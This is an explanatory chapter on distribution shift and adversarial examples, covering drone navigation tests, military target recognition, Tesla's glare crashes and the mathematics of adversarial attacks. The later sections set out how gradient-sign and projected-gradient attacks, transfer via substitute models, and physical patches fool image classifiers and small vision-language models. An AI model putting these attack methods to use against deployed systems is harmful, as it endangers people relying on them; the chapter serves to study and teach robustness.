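The benchmarks in the previous section scored models on fixed collections of pictures. When a neural network steers a drone, each command moves the camera and changes the images the network receives next. A small steering error can take the drone to a viewpoint missing from its training recordings, where another error is more likely. Accuracy on recorded pictures can therefore be a poor predictor of success in flight.

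### Flying to a red chair

In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks* (2023), Chahine, Hasani and colleagues at MIT report the most careful flight experiment of this kind. A pilot flew a drone by hand towards several objects in a wood, and the drone recorded its camera images and the pilot's commands. The researchers trained networks to predict the commands from the images, a method called *imitation learning*, and then trained them further on flights to one of the objects, a red camping chair. Nobody marked the chair in the images, so a network could fit the recordings by steering towards the chair or by relying on anything else in the wood that correlated with the pilot's commands.

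The researchers compared six designs. All had the same kind of convolutional network for processing each image, and they differed in how they carried information from one image to the next. One was the LSTM, a long-established network with a memory. Two others, the NCP and the CfC, are "liquid" networks, which members of the group had helped to develop. Each cell of a liquid network holds a number x that changes at the rate

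dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)·x + f·A

where τ and A are constants for that cell, and f depends on the current input and the state of the network. When f is large, x changes quickly and the cell soon forgets its earlier value. The input therefore helps to set the speed of the network's memory. The NCP solves this equation numerically, while the CfC uses a formula that approximates the solution and is faster to compute.

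Each flight began about 10 metres from the chair. It counted as a success if the drone came within 2 metres of the chair and kept it in the centre of the picture for 10 seconds. The team flew each network 40 times in each of four places. The first was the training spot in the wood, and the second was a neighbouring part of the wood. The third was a campus lawn surrounded by buildings and reflective metal structures, and the fourth was a brick patio with several other chairs, some also red.

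| Network | Training spot | Nearby wood | Campus lawn | Brick patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC (liquid) | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| NCP (liquid) | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| TCN | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At the training spot, where the pilot had flown, the CfC succeeded on 34 flights and the LSTM on 33, so tests there alone would have given no reason to prefer either network. On the patio, the CfC succeeded on 27 flights and the LSTM on 11. The NCP succeeded on every flight at the training spot but did slightly worse than the LSTM on the lawn.

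It is unclear whether the training loss would have predicted these differences. For each design, the researchers tried many settings and kept the version with the lowest combined loss on the training recordings and a validation set held out for such choices, but the article's main text does not report these losses.

With 40 flights, chance alone can move a success rate by about 15 points either way. On the patio, chance could easily explain the difference between the two liquid networks, but not the difference between the CfC and the LSTM. The researchers describe choosing one final model per design, so repeating the flights doesn't reveal how much the results depended on a single training run. Another random seed might have given different results, as it did with McCoy and colleagues' BERTs. Light and wind also varied. The ODE-RNN did 20 points better in the nearby wood than where its training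 data was collected, which is hard to explain by scenery alone.

Distance had a larger effect than scenery. In the training wood, with the chair in shade, the LSTM succeeded on all ten flights from 10 metres and on none from 20 or 30 metres. The CfC succeeded on all ten from 10 metres, nine from 20 and two from 30. The ranking of the networks depends on which change is tested. When the team hid half of the chair behind a black curtain on the lawn, the LSTM's success rate fell by about 60% and the CfC's by about 30%, while the NCP's stayed roughly the same.

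The training recordings covered summer, autumn and winter. The researchers tested changes in image quality separately, on recorded frames instead of in flight. They altered the frames' brightness, contrast, colour saturation and noise, and calculated how far the network's new commands would have taken the drone from its original path. The CfC's path changed least. The LSTM was also among the less affected networks, although it did badly on the patio. Taori and colleagues had found a similar mismatch with image classifiers.

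In two of the LSTM's failures that Chahine and colleagues illustrate, a heat map showed that the image-processing part responded to the chair, but the drone still lost it. They suggest that the memory part may not have properly used the image-processing part's output.

Chahine and colleagues attribute the liquid networks' success to an ability to capture the causes of the pilot's actions. They argue that the networks' equations satisfy the definition of a dynamic causal model, a framework from neuroscience. But the definition concerns the form of the equations, so a liquid network that had learned to follow the background would satisfy it too. The NCP satisfies it and still failed on 17 of its 40 flights over the lawn. The flights are good evidence that a network's design affects which rule it learns, but weaker evidence for the causal explanation. The researchers also claim that this level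 of robustness is "exclusive to liquid networks", which is too strong for a comparison with four other designs. None of the four was a large pretrained model, which the researchers considered too demanding for a drone's onboard computer.

### A guarantee for new obstacle courses

Test flights measure a drone's success only in the places where it has flown. Researchers at Princeton have tried to prove a minimum success rate for obstacle courses the drone has not yet flown. Princeton University's *Machine learning guarantees robots’ performance in unknown territory* describes how they adapted generalization theory, the branch of statistics behind the error bounds in the earlier sections. Each example is a whole obstacle course instead of a labelled picture.

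The team trained a controller on 1,000 simulated courses and calculated a guaranteed success rate of 88.4%. They then flew a small drone down a 60-foot corridor with cardboard cylinders in its way, and it avoided them all on 18 of 20 flights. This result is consistent with the guarantee but is only weak evidence for it, because a drone with a true success rate of 75% would do at least as well about 9% of the time.

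Alec Farid, one of the researchers, says that such methods require special assumptions, including one about how similar the new environments are to those used in training. In the standard theory, both come from the same probability distribution. The corridor was new to the drone in that the cylinders stood in a new arrangement. This assumption does not cover the change from simulation to a real corridor, so the guarantee carries over only as far as the simulation is realistic.

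Even when their assumptions held, the Princeton guarantees ranged from about 80% to 95%, depending on the task. At 95%, one flight in twenty could fail, and Anirudha Majumdar, who leads the laboratory, said that this rate "probably isn't good enough" for a drone in a real environment.

### Wrong three times out of four, and confident

Military reports describe larger drops in accuracy than most of the academic benchmarks, but in far less detail. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a recent test of an experimental target recogniser. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program had learned from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It was then tested on data from a different sensor, which was used to look for several missiles from almost directly above.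 Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

If he meant that the program's average confidence was 90%, someone who relied on that number would expect about 10 mistakes in 100 identifications but would get about 75. Classifiers are often overconfident in this way. Softmax probabilities add up to one even for a very strange image, so a network may give one of its categories a high probability unless its makers add a separate way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

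Simpson's remarks are the only evidence. He did not say how many images were used or how accurate the program was in the original conditions, where it reportedly performed well. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account doesn't show how much each contributed. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator cited in the article, explains that a recogniser becomes brittle when its data contain too much of one viewpoint and too little of the others. Makers of driverless cars can send out vehicles to collect the missing pictures, but armed forces have far fewer opportunities to photograph another country's missiles from every side.

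### Project Maven in snow and jungle

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, uses image recognition to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone and satellite pictures. Its first product went to the Middle East that December. A week after the trials began, it was right about 80% of the time, according to press reports repeated in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

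Later figures are lower. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's figure was closer to 60% and fell to 30% in snow. White ground and snow-covered vehicles could make the task harder for people too. The reports that repeat these numbers give no figure for soldiers in snow, so they don't show how much of Maven's drop came from the software and how much from harder pictures.

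*Point, click, destroy*, a review of journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book about Maven, mentions models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan and 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. This resembles the camera-trap results, although the review doesn't describe any test that separated the effect of the background from the effects of the people, their clothes or the camera. The models also had trouble in Ukraine with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Losing a turret changes the tank itself, so a network that ignored the background could still miss the tank.

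These percentages can't be read as a single series because they come from different years, models and kinds of object, and none of the reports defines success. A detector can find a larger share of tanks by marking more objects as tanks, but this also produces more false alarms, so one percentage is not enough to describe its performance. According to all the reports, accuracy dropped when the surroundings changed, but they don't give enough information to estimate the drop precisely.

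The programme has continued to grow despite these results. According to Lawfare, Maven's software reportedly supported US operations against Iran and in Venezuela in the first half of 2026. Reports of its use do not show how accurate the current models are.

### Trucks with stripes

In June 2026, pictures appeared of Russian military trucks in Ukraine painted with bold black-and-white stripes. The pattern resembled the "dazzle" camouflage of First World War ships. Experts told RFE/RL that it was meant to confuse the image recognition in Ukrainian drones, which had begun to hit Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front.

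Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", because they no longer look like the images in the classifier's training data. He expected any one pattern to work only briefly, because developers could retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of painted trucks. The Russians could then change the paint and restart the cycle. A later picture showed a truck with swirls instead of stripes. Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, agreed that an unfamiliar pattern would affect a detector.

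The paint causes a distribution shift, and because people chose it in the hope of causing errors, a painted truck that causes a classifier to err would also be an adversarial example in the broad sense. There is no sign that anyone calculated the stripes to exploit a particular model, as researchers do with adversarial patches.

Other commentators doubt that the stripes matter. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian news report, quotes the Ukrainian publication Defence Express, which argues that the paint will probably have little effect as long as human operators help to choose the targets. An operator with a thermal camera might not notice the paint. Ukrainian analysts in UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* call the approach practically pointless against machine vision, because the original dazzle paint was meant to mislead optical rangefinders aimed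 at large, distant ships. That is a good reason not to expect the stripes to work as they did in 1917, but they could still affect an image classifier, which can depend on colour and texture in ways that a rangefinder does not.

None of these reports gives a measured effect. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a notice from Humphreys's own group, repeats his explanation without any test results. As of early October 2026, no one seems to have published a comparison of hit rates for striped and ordinary trucks, or any substantial later news about the tactic. Vesti.bg mentions that a monitoring group located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, but that total doesn't show how the paint affected a truck's chance of being hit.

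A similar claim circulated earlier about Russian aircraft photographed in 2023 with tyres on their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024, also without giving figures, that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising such an aircraft as a plane.

De Cubber also pointed out that makers do not always want a detector to generalize broadly. They would not want one trained on military buses to put school buses in the same category. A narrow rule might miss a repainted military truck, while a broader one might include civilian vehicles. The training pictures show which vehicles count as targets, but they may not show which differences from those vehicles should matter.

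### Guidance that improved hit rates

Other reports from Ukraine describe software that made drones more successful in difficult conditions. With *terminal guidance*, an operator selects a target on the screen and the drone's computer steers the last part of the flight. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance had raised drones' success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These are field estimates made without a controlled comparison, and may not apply to every type of drone.

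Much of this gain has little to do with better recognition of unfamiliar objects. Radio jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, especially near the end of the flight. A computer on board can keep guiding the drone without the link, so the hit rate may rise a great deal even if the software is no better than a person at telling vehicles apart. Similarly, an unnamed source told CNN in 2024 that Ukraine's long-range drones used onboard satellite and terrain data to stay accurate under jamming.

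The task is also easier in one respect, because once a person has selected a truck, the computer has to follow it from one frame to the next and may not need to recognise it as a truck. Unusual paint could then matter much less. The US-made Hornet, one of the drones in the campaign against Russian supply vehicles, reportedly attacks an object only after an operator has selected it, though AI may flag it first. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed initiative for defence technology, told RFE/RL that a person always authorises strikes.

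He also said that Ukrainian developers were "continuously adapting" to new camouflage, but declined to give details. If they can retrain a model within days, a pattern that works at first may soon stop working. This would support Humphreys's explanation, since retraining on new pictures brings the painted trucks into the training distribution. But there is no public data on how quickly developers retrain these models or how much accuracy retraining restores.

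A hit rate alone does not show why a drone missed. The classifier may have failed to recognise the target, but jamming, wind or a broken motor could have produced the same result. If an outdated target list still describes a building as a barracks after its use has changed, a drone that recognises the building perfectly will reach the wrong target, and more varied training pictures would not prevent the error. To attribute a miss to learned perception, investigators need at least the images the system received and the answer it gave. Most public reports from Ukraine contain neither, so they provide little evidence either way about how often distribution shift causes drones to fail.

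### Cars in glare and dust

Road vehicle failures are better documented publicly because regulators can demand data from manufacturers. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), after four reported crashes in poor visibility. Despite its name, the system requires an attentive driver who can take over. It perceives the road with cameras alone, and in 2021 Tesla added software to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated.

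NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the official summary of the first stage, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, FSD did not detect conditions such as glare or airborne dust that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the collision. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

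Part of this problem differs from the cow-and-camel example, because if glare completely hides the car ahead from the camera, no rule can recover it from that image, whatever the training data contained. The intended answer is then to detect that the view is inadequate and warn the driver in time, which is the ability the inquiry concerns. A wrong answer about the road is much more dangerous when the computer does not detect that it is unreliable and the driver is unaware of the problem, as with the Air Force's confident recogniser.

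Tesla began work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla has also publicly claimed that a new way of processing camera signals eliminates the loss of vision from glare. NHTSA wrote in March 2026 that it did not know when Tesla had released the detection update or which vehicles had it.

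Nine crashes among an estimated 2.4 million vehicles do not give a crash rate, because NHTSA does not state how far those vehicles drove with FSD in glare or dust. Its summary also does not compare FSD with human drivers in the same conditions. Gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a consistent search for crashes, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The inquiry now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. NHTSA sent Tesla further questions in July. In August it gave the company more time to answer some of them, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

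## How a small perturbation changes a classifier's answer

Unlike stripes on a truck or glare on a camera, the changes Szegedy and colleagues made to the pictures they gave AlexNet were almost invisible. They found these changes by calculation, and anyone with a copy of a network's parameters can do something similar, using much the same mathematics used to train the network.

### The attack as an optimisation

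Training keeps the pictures fixed and adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss. An attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss. Let x be the picture, y its correct label and δ the change, with one number for each pixel value. The attacker looks for the δ that gives

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ε is the *perturbation budget*, the largest change the attack may make, and ‖δ‖ is a norm, which measures the size of δ. The most common norm, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values in an ordinary digital picture run from 0 to 255. If a program rescales them to run from 0 to 1, a budget of 1/255 lets all the values change at once, each by up to one grey level in either direction.

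*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses this formula to attack networks and to train them to resist attacks. Developers can also use the formula to score a model by its *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget.

Szegedy and colleagues had instead looked for the smallest change that would produce a particular wrong label while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard when the classifier is a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label, then searched for the weighting that gave the smallest successful change. This worked but was slow, and a much faster method came from studying a simpler kind of model.

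### A linear score

Suppose a classifier computes a single score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A positive score means "camel" and a negative one means "cow". Adding δ to the picture changes the score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. Each term depends only on its own pixel value, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker moves a pixel value up by ε if its weight is positive and down by ε if its weight is negative. The best change is therefore δ = ε·sign(w), and it raises the score by

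ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε·n·m

where m is the average size of a weight.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), it gives a picture with a score of −2.95 a 5% probability of being a camel. Changing each pixel value by at most one grey level raises the score to 2.95 and the probability to 95%.

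Random changes of the same size shift the score far less, because most of their effects cancel out. If every weight has magnitude 0.01, moving each value up or down at random typically shifts the score by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than the calculated change does. This is why a network can classify a very noisy picture correctly and still fail on one that looks untouched.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives this derivation and tests it on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Perturbing the images with ε = 0.25 raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A change of that size is easy to see, but people can still read the digits because the originals are almost purely black and white. The pattern of changes doesn't look like any part of a 3 or a 7 to a person.

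### From a score to a network

A neural network is not linear, but over a short distance its loss is approximately so:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which shows how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. The gradient now plays the part of the weights, and the best small change is

δ = ε·sign(g)

This is the *fast gradient sign method*. Computing g takes one backward pass through the network, using the same algorithm that computes gradients during training.

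In the best-known demonstration, the researchers applied the method to a photograph of a panda, changing each pixel value by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the figures reprinted in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview written for radiologists.

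The same researchers also tested how often the method works by applying it to whole test sets. With ε = 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits, at an average confidence of 97.6%. With ε = 0.1, another misclassified about 87% of altered CIFAR-10 pictures.

### Many small steps

The gradient describes the slope only at the original picture. The loss curves, so the best direction for some pixel values may change along the way, and a single full step can overshoot. *Projected gradient descent* takes small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each one:

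x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α·sign(g_t) )

Here α is the size of a step, g_t is the gradient at the current picture, and Π returns any pixel value that has left the budget to the nearest allowed one. If a value started at 100 and the budget is 8 grey levels, a step that takes it to 110 ends at 108. (The steps go up the loss, but the name has stuck.)

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, compared single-step attacks with attacks that repeat small steps, using a network called Inception v3 and all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. A single step with a budget of two grey levels roughly halved the network's accuracy. Larger budgets added little at first, and the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites an error rate of 63–69% for single-step attacks with budgets from 2 to 32. Above 32, the single step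 mostly destroyed the picture for people too. Repeated small steps caused more errors at small budgets and left the picture intact.

Kurakin and colleagues noticed that many of the errors were uninteresting, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore made a version of the attack that moves each picture towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. This version made the network misclassify most pictures, even when the allowed change was fairly small.

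None of these methods is sure to find the worst possible change. To test how much they miss, Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points within the budget around each of several test pictures. The runs ended far apart but with very similar losses. The researchers concluded that attacks based only on gradients are unlikely to do much better, though they could not exclude a few isolated points with a far higher loss. A failed attack therefore does not prove that the model is correct everywhere within the budget, and robust accuracy measured this way may be too high.

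### Examples that carry over

Both methods need the network's gradient, and therefore its parameters. But an adversarial example made for one model often misleads another. Researchers call this *transfer*. To test how far it goes, Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST's training images into two halves. They trained two networks with different designs on one half, and a third, with the same design as the first network, on the other. They then altered test images to mislead the first network and tested all three networks on them. The table gives the error rates.

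| Change to the digits | First network | Different design, same half | Same design, other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that misled the first network (average size 0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same direction, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest successful change moves a digit only just past the point where the first network's answer changes, so it often doesn't change the other networks' answers. A larger change in the same direction caused the third network to misclassify 43% of the digits, even though it shared no training examples with the first.

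Different models often give the same wrong answer to an altered input. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified a digit altered to mislead the deep network, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the nine other digits, they would agree about 11% of the time. Averaging models trained with different seeds helped little. A combination of twelve networks misclassified 87.9% of digits altered to mislead just one of them, and 91.1% of those altered to mislead all twelve.

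A related experiment, described in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), used pictures that people can't recognise as anything. Researchers evolved the pictures until GoogLeNet labelled them with high confidence. With a thousand possible labels to choose from, AlexNet gave 20.7% of the pictures the same label as GoogLeNet had.

Adversarial changes transfer between separately trained networks, which shows that the networks share more than their correct answers. If each network had learned an arbitrary function from the enormous number that fit the data, a change calculated for one would affect another about as little as random noise. The two halves of MNIST had no images in common, but they came from the same distribution, and the networks' training procedures were similar. The distribution and the inductive bias together seem to lead networks to rely on some of the same patterns,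 including patterns that people don't use. McCoy and colleagues' BERTs similarly shared a word-overlap shortcut.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated that the adversarial examples around a picture fill a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant fraction of it. They also found that the models' decision boundaries lie close together in every kind of direction, including harmless ones. But they constructed cases in which adversarial examples don't transfer between models, so having the same task doesn't guarantee transfer. Researchers disagree about what the shared patterns are, and the next section covers their explanations.

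Transfer also matters in practice because an attacker may not need the model's parameters. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explains that someone who can only see a system's answers can train a substitute model to imitate them, and that adversarial examples made for the substitute often work on the original.

### On paper, on signs and on a turtle

Such fine changes can still fool a classifier after the picture is printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered pictures on an office printer, photographed them with a phone under ordinary indoor lighting, and gave the photographs to Inception v3. Inception v3 misclassified a large fraction of them, even though the researchers had not allowed for the camera when they calculated the changes. In a demonstration, a phone app that used a different copy of the technology recognised a clean print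 of a washing machine but not the altered prints.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports a stronger version, which used the network's answers to the photographs to calculate the changes. Changes of 2 to 16 grey levels reduced accuracy on the photographs to zero in many cases. The same pictures worked poorly when the researchers gave them directly to the network, so the attacks were fitted to the combination of printer, camera and network.

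Altering a road sign or other solid object to fool a classifier is harder because the camera sees it from changing distances and angles. In 2017, Lu and colleagues argued that this would largely protect cars, after finding that altered stop signs misled a detector only from some positions. Eykholt and colleagues then designed black and white stickers to work from many positions and put them on a real stop sign. Their classifier labeled it a speed limit sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. They had trained the classifier, a small network, themselves and gave it pictures already cropped to the sign, so the result does not show what a complete driving system would do.

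Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) made a 3D-printed turtle with an altered pattern on its shell and skin. Inception v3 labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different angles, and a turtle in two. Brown and colleagues (2017) placed a brightly coloured printed patch beside a banana, which made a network label the scene a toaster. People can easily see the altered pattern and the patch, but they still recognise the turtle and the banana.

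### Patches on small vision-language models

Since then, developers have begun to replace conventional object detectors with *vision-language models*, which find objects in response to a written request. Some are small enough to run on a robot or a vehicle. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) compared five of these models with six detectors. Each model had to draw a box around the only person in a picture. For each model, the researchers calculated a patch to suppress its answer and digitally placed the patch on the person's body.

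Covering part of a person can also make a model miss them, so the researchers first put a plain grey square where the patch would go and counted only the pictures in which the model still found the person. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. By this measure, the patches succeeded on 18% to 78% of pictures with the detectors and on 9% to 58% with the vision-language models. These ranges overlap so much that replacing one type of model with the other would not ensure safety.

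The models also failed in different ways. Some returned no box (*omission*). Others put a box around the patch (*substitution*) or somewhere that matched neither the patch nor the person (*displacement*). The researchers calculated the patches on everyday photographs, then tested them on street scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, recorded from a moving vehicle. The table shows the percentage of pictures with each kind of failure for four of the models.

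| Model | Scenes | Omission | Substitution | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s (detector) | Everyday | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| | Waymo | 81.5 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Grounding DINO Tiny (detector that takes written requests) | Everyday | 49.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 |
| | Waymo | 8.8 | 16.6 | 36.7 |
| InternVL3-2B (vision-language) | Everyday | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| | Waymo | 4.6 | 1.3 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (vision-language) | Everyday | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 |
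| | Waymo | 0.0 | 0.9 | 38.8 |

On the Waymo scenes, InternVL3-2B and both versions of Grounding DINO changed from mostly missing the person to mostly putting the box in the wrong place. YOLO11s and the other conventional detectors still mostly missed the person. Qwen3-VL-2B never omitted a box in either set. Liang and colleagues connect this with how the models format their output. InternVL3-2B begins with a marker that opens a box, and a patch can suppress that marker. Qwen3-VL-2B writes coordinates as ordinary text whether or not it has detected anyone.

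Liang and colleagues consider a misplaced box more dangerous than a missing one, because a planning program can't distinguish it from a correct answer. This holds in their test, where every picture contained a person, so a missing box was always an error. On a real road there is often nobody to detect, so a planner couldn't identify a missing box as an error either. A misplaced box might even make a car slow down, though it could also make the car avoid the wrong place.

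The Waymo results are also less certain than they look. Even without a patch, InternVL3-2B found the person in only 27.6% of those scenes, so its figures come from 305 of the 999 pictures. The failure rates also depend heavily on the test settings. When the researchers required an overlap of 90% instead of 50%, Qwen3-VL-2B's failure rate on everyday pictures rose from 20.1% to 95.6%. For MiniCPM-V 4.6, rewording the request raised the rate from 9.2% to 42.7% with the same patch. The researchers did not print or photograph any of the patches.

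Some of the everyday pictures showed people in shirts designed to defeat older detectors. Without a new patch, all eleven models found the person in at least 95% of these pictures, so attacks designed for old models can fail on new ones.

### Do the changes affect people?

People don't see a gibbon in the altered panda, but such changes may still affect them. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018) describes how changes calculated to mislead many networks at once sometimes look meaningful to people. A cat altered to be labelled "dog", for example, may look a little like a dog.

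The researchers showed people altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. The changes were large enough to notice, and they made people choose the wrong category more often. They caused fewer errors when the researchers turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it, which kept its size but broke its relation to the picture. When a picture showed neither category, the changes made people more likely to choose the one the researchers had targeted.

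Any picture is harder to recognise when seen very briefly, so the effect might have disappeared with more time. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, although the picture showed something else. People picked the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two grey levels.

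These perturbations only slightly bias people's forced choices, whereas GoogLeNet confidently answered "gibbon". But the comparison is not quite even, because the attack on GoogLeNet used the network's own gradient, and nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system. Every perturbation shown to people so far had to transfer from a machine. The fair comparison is with transfer between machines, which is also much weaker than a direct attack. The experiments show that people and networks share some sensitivity to these patterns, but not how people would respond to perturbations calculated for their own visual systems.

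### Who would limit themselves to small changes?

Most of this research studies what an attacker can do with changes too small to notice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) object that real attackers are seldom limited to such changes. One co-author, Ian Goodfellow, had helped to introduce the gradient-sign method. The paper describes someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and needs to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. Viewers will notice changes to the video, but they want the pirate to succeed, so the stream only has to remain watchable. The pirate can crop it or film a television screen.

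Other attackers face other limits. A program that carries a virus has to keep working after its author disguises it, but no person needs to look at it. Someone who plays a hidden command to a voice assistant may need a recording that sounds innocent, but can choose any recording that does. Considering only small perturbations leaves out most of what these attackers could do. The painted trucks in Ukraine also support this objection, since the stripes are meant for a camera and it doesn't matter whether people see them too.

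Gilmer and colleagues conclude that defences against tiny changes mostly address abstract games rather than real threats. They want researchers who claim to improve security to state what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change and who moves first. The order matters a lot. If the attacker must commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples and retrain, as Humphreys expected Ukrainian developers to do with the striped trucks.

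This is a strong objection to treating robust accuracy as a measure of security. It is a much weaker objection to using small changes to study what a model has learned, and Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are reasons other than security to study them. OpenAI's article describes the value of such research as closing the gap between what designers intend and how their algorithms behave. Keeping the changes small is useful for that purpose because the intended answer is known in advance. If every pixel value in an image of a panda moves by one grey level, the image still shows a panda, and nobody has to label it again. If the network now classifies it as a gibbon, its answer must depend on something other than what people use to recognise pandas.

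However, the test can only reveal whether a network relies on features that a small change can alter. A budget of one grey level is enough to disturb a faint pattern spread over a whole picture, but it can't turn grass into sand. A network could therefore give the same answer after every change within that budget and still recognise cows by the grass they stand on.

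## Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers can make adversarial examples for almost any image classifier, but they disagree about why this is so easy. A network's answers for images almost identical to a given picture may be partly arbitrary, in which case better training might remove the problem. Alternatively, the small change that fools the network may alter a pattern that actually predicts the label, so a more accurate network could be just as vulnerable.

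### Many small effects

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* blames linearity, which lets thousands of tiny changes add up to a large one.

This explanation seems incomplete. If it were sufficient, one full step along the gradient should work about as well as many small steps, but Kurakin and colleagues found that repeated small steps caused more errors at small perturbation budgets. Less linear networks should also be harder to mislead, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

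Linearity alone also doesn't make a classifier vulnerable. Suppose a classifier tells white squares from black ones by adding up all the pixel values. It is linear, but changing each pixel by one grey level hardly matters, because white and black squares differ by 255 grey levels in every pixel. Small changes add up to a wrong answer only if the classifier relies on small differences, and linearity doesn't explain why trained networks would rely on them.

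### Errors that are never far away

Other researchers attributed adversarial examples to the number of dimensions in the input. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three values each, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, where distances behave differently than in two or three dimensions.

The effect is easiest to calculate for artificial data. Suppose that each of the n values in an input follows its own bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that a classifier errs on a share p of all inputs. A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then implies that at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of

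Φ⁻¹(1 − p)

from an error, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For an error rate of 1% this distance is 2.3, whatever the shape of the region where the errors lie. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, but it does affect how far apart the inputs are. With 3,072 values, two random inputs are typically about 78 apart, so an error at a distance of 2.3 is very close. Better accuracy helps only slowly. To push the typical distance up to 10, the classifier could make no more than about one error in 10^23 inputs.

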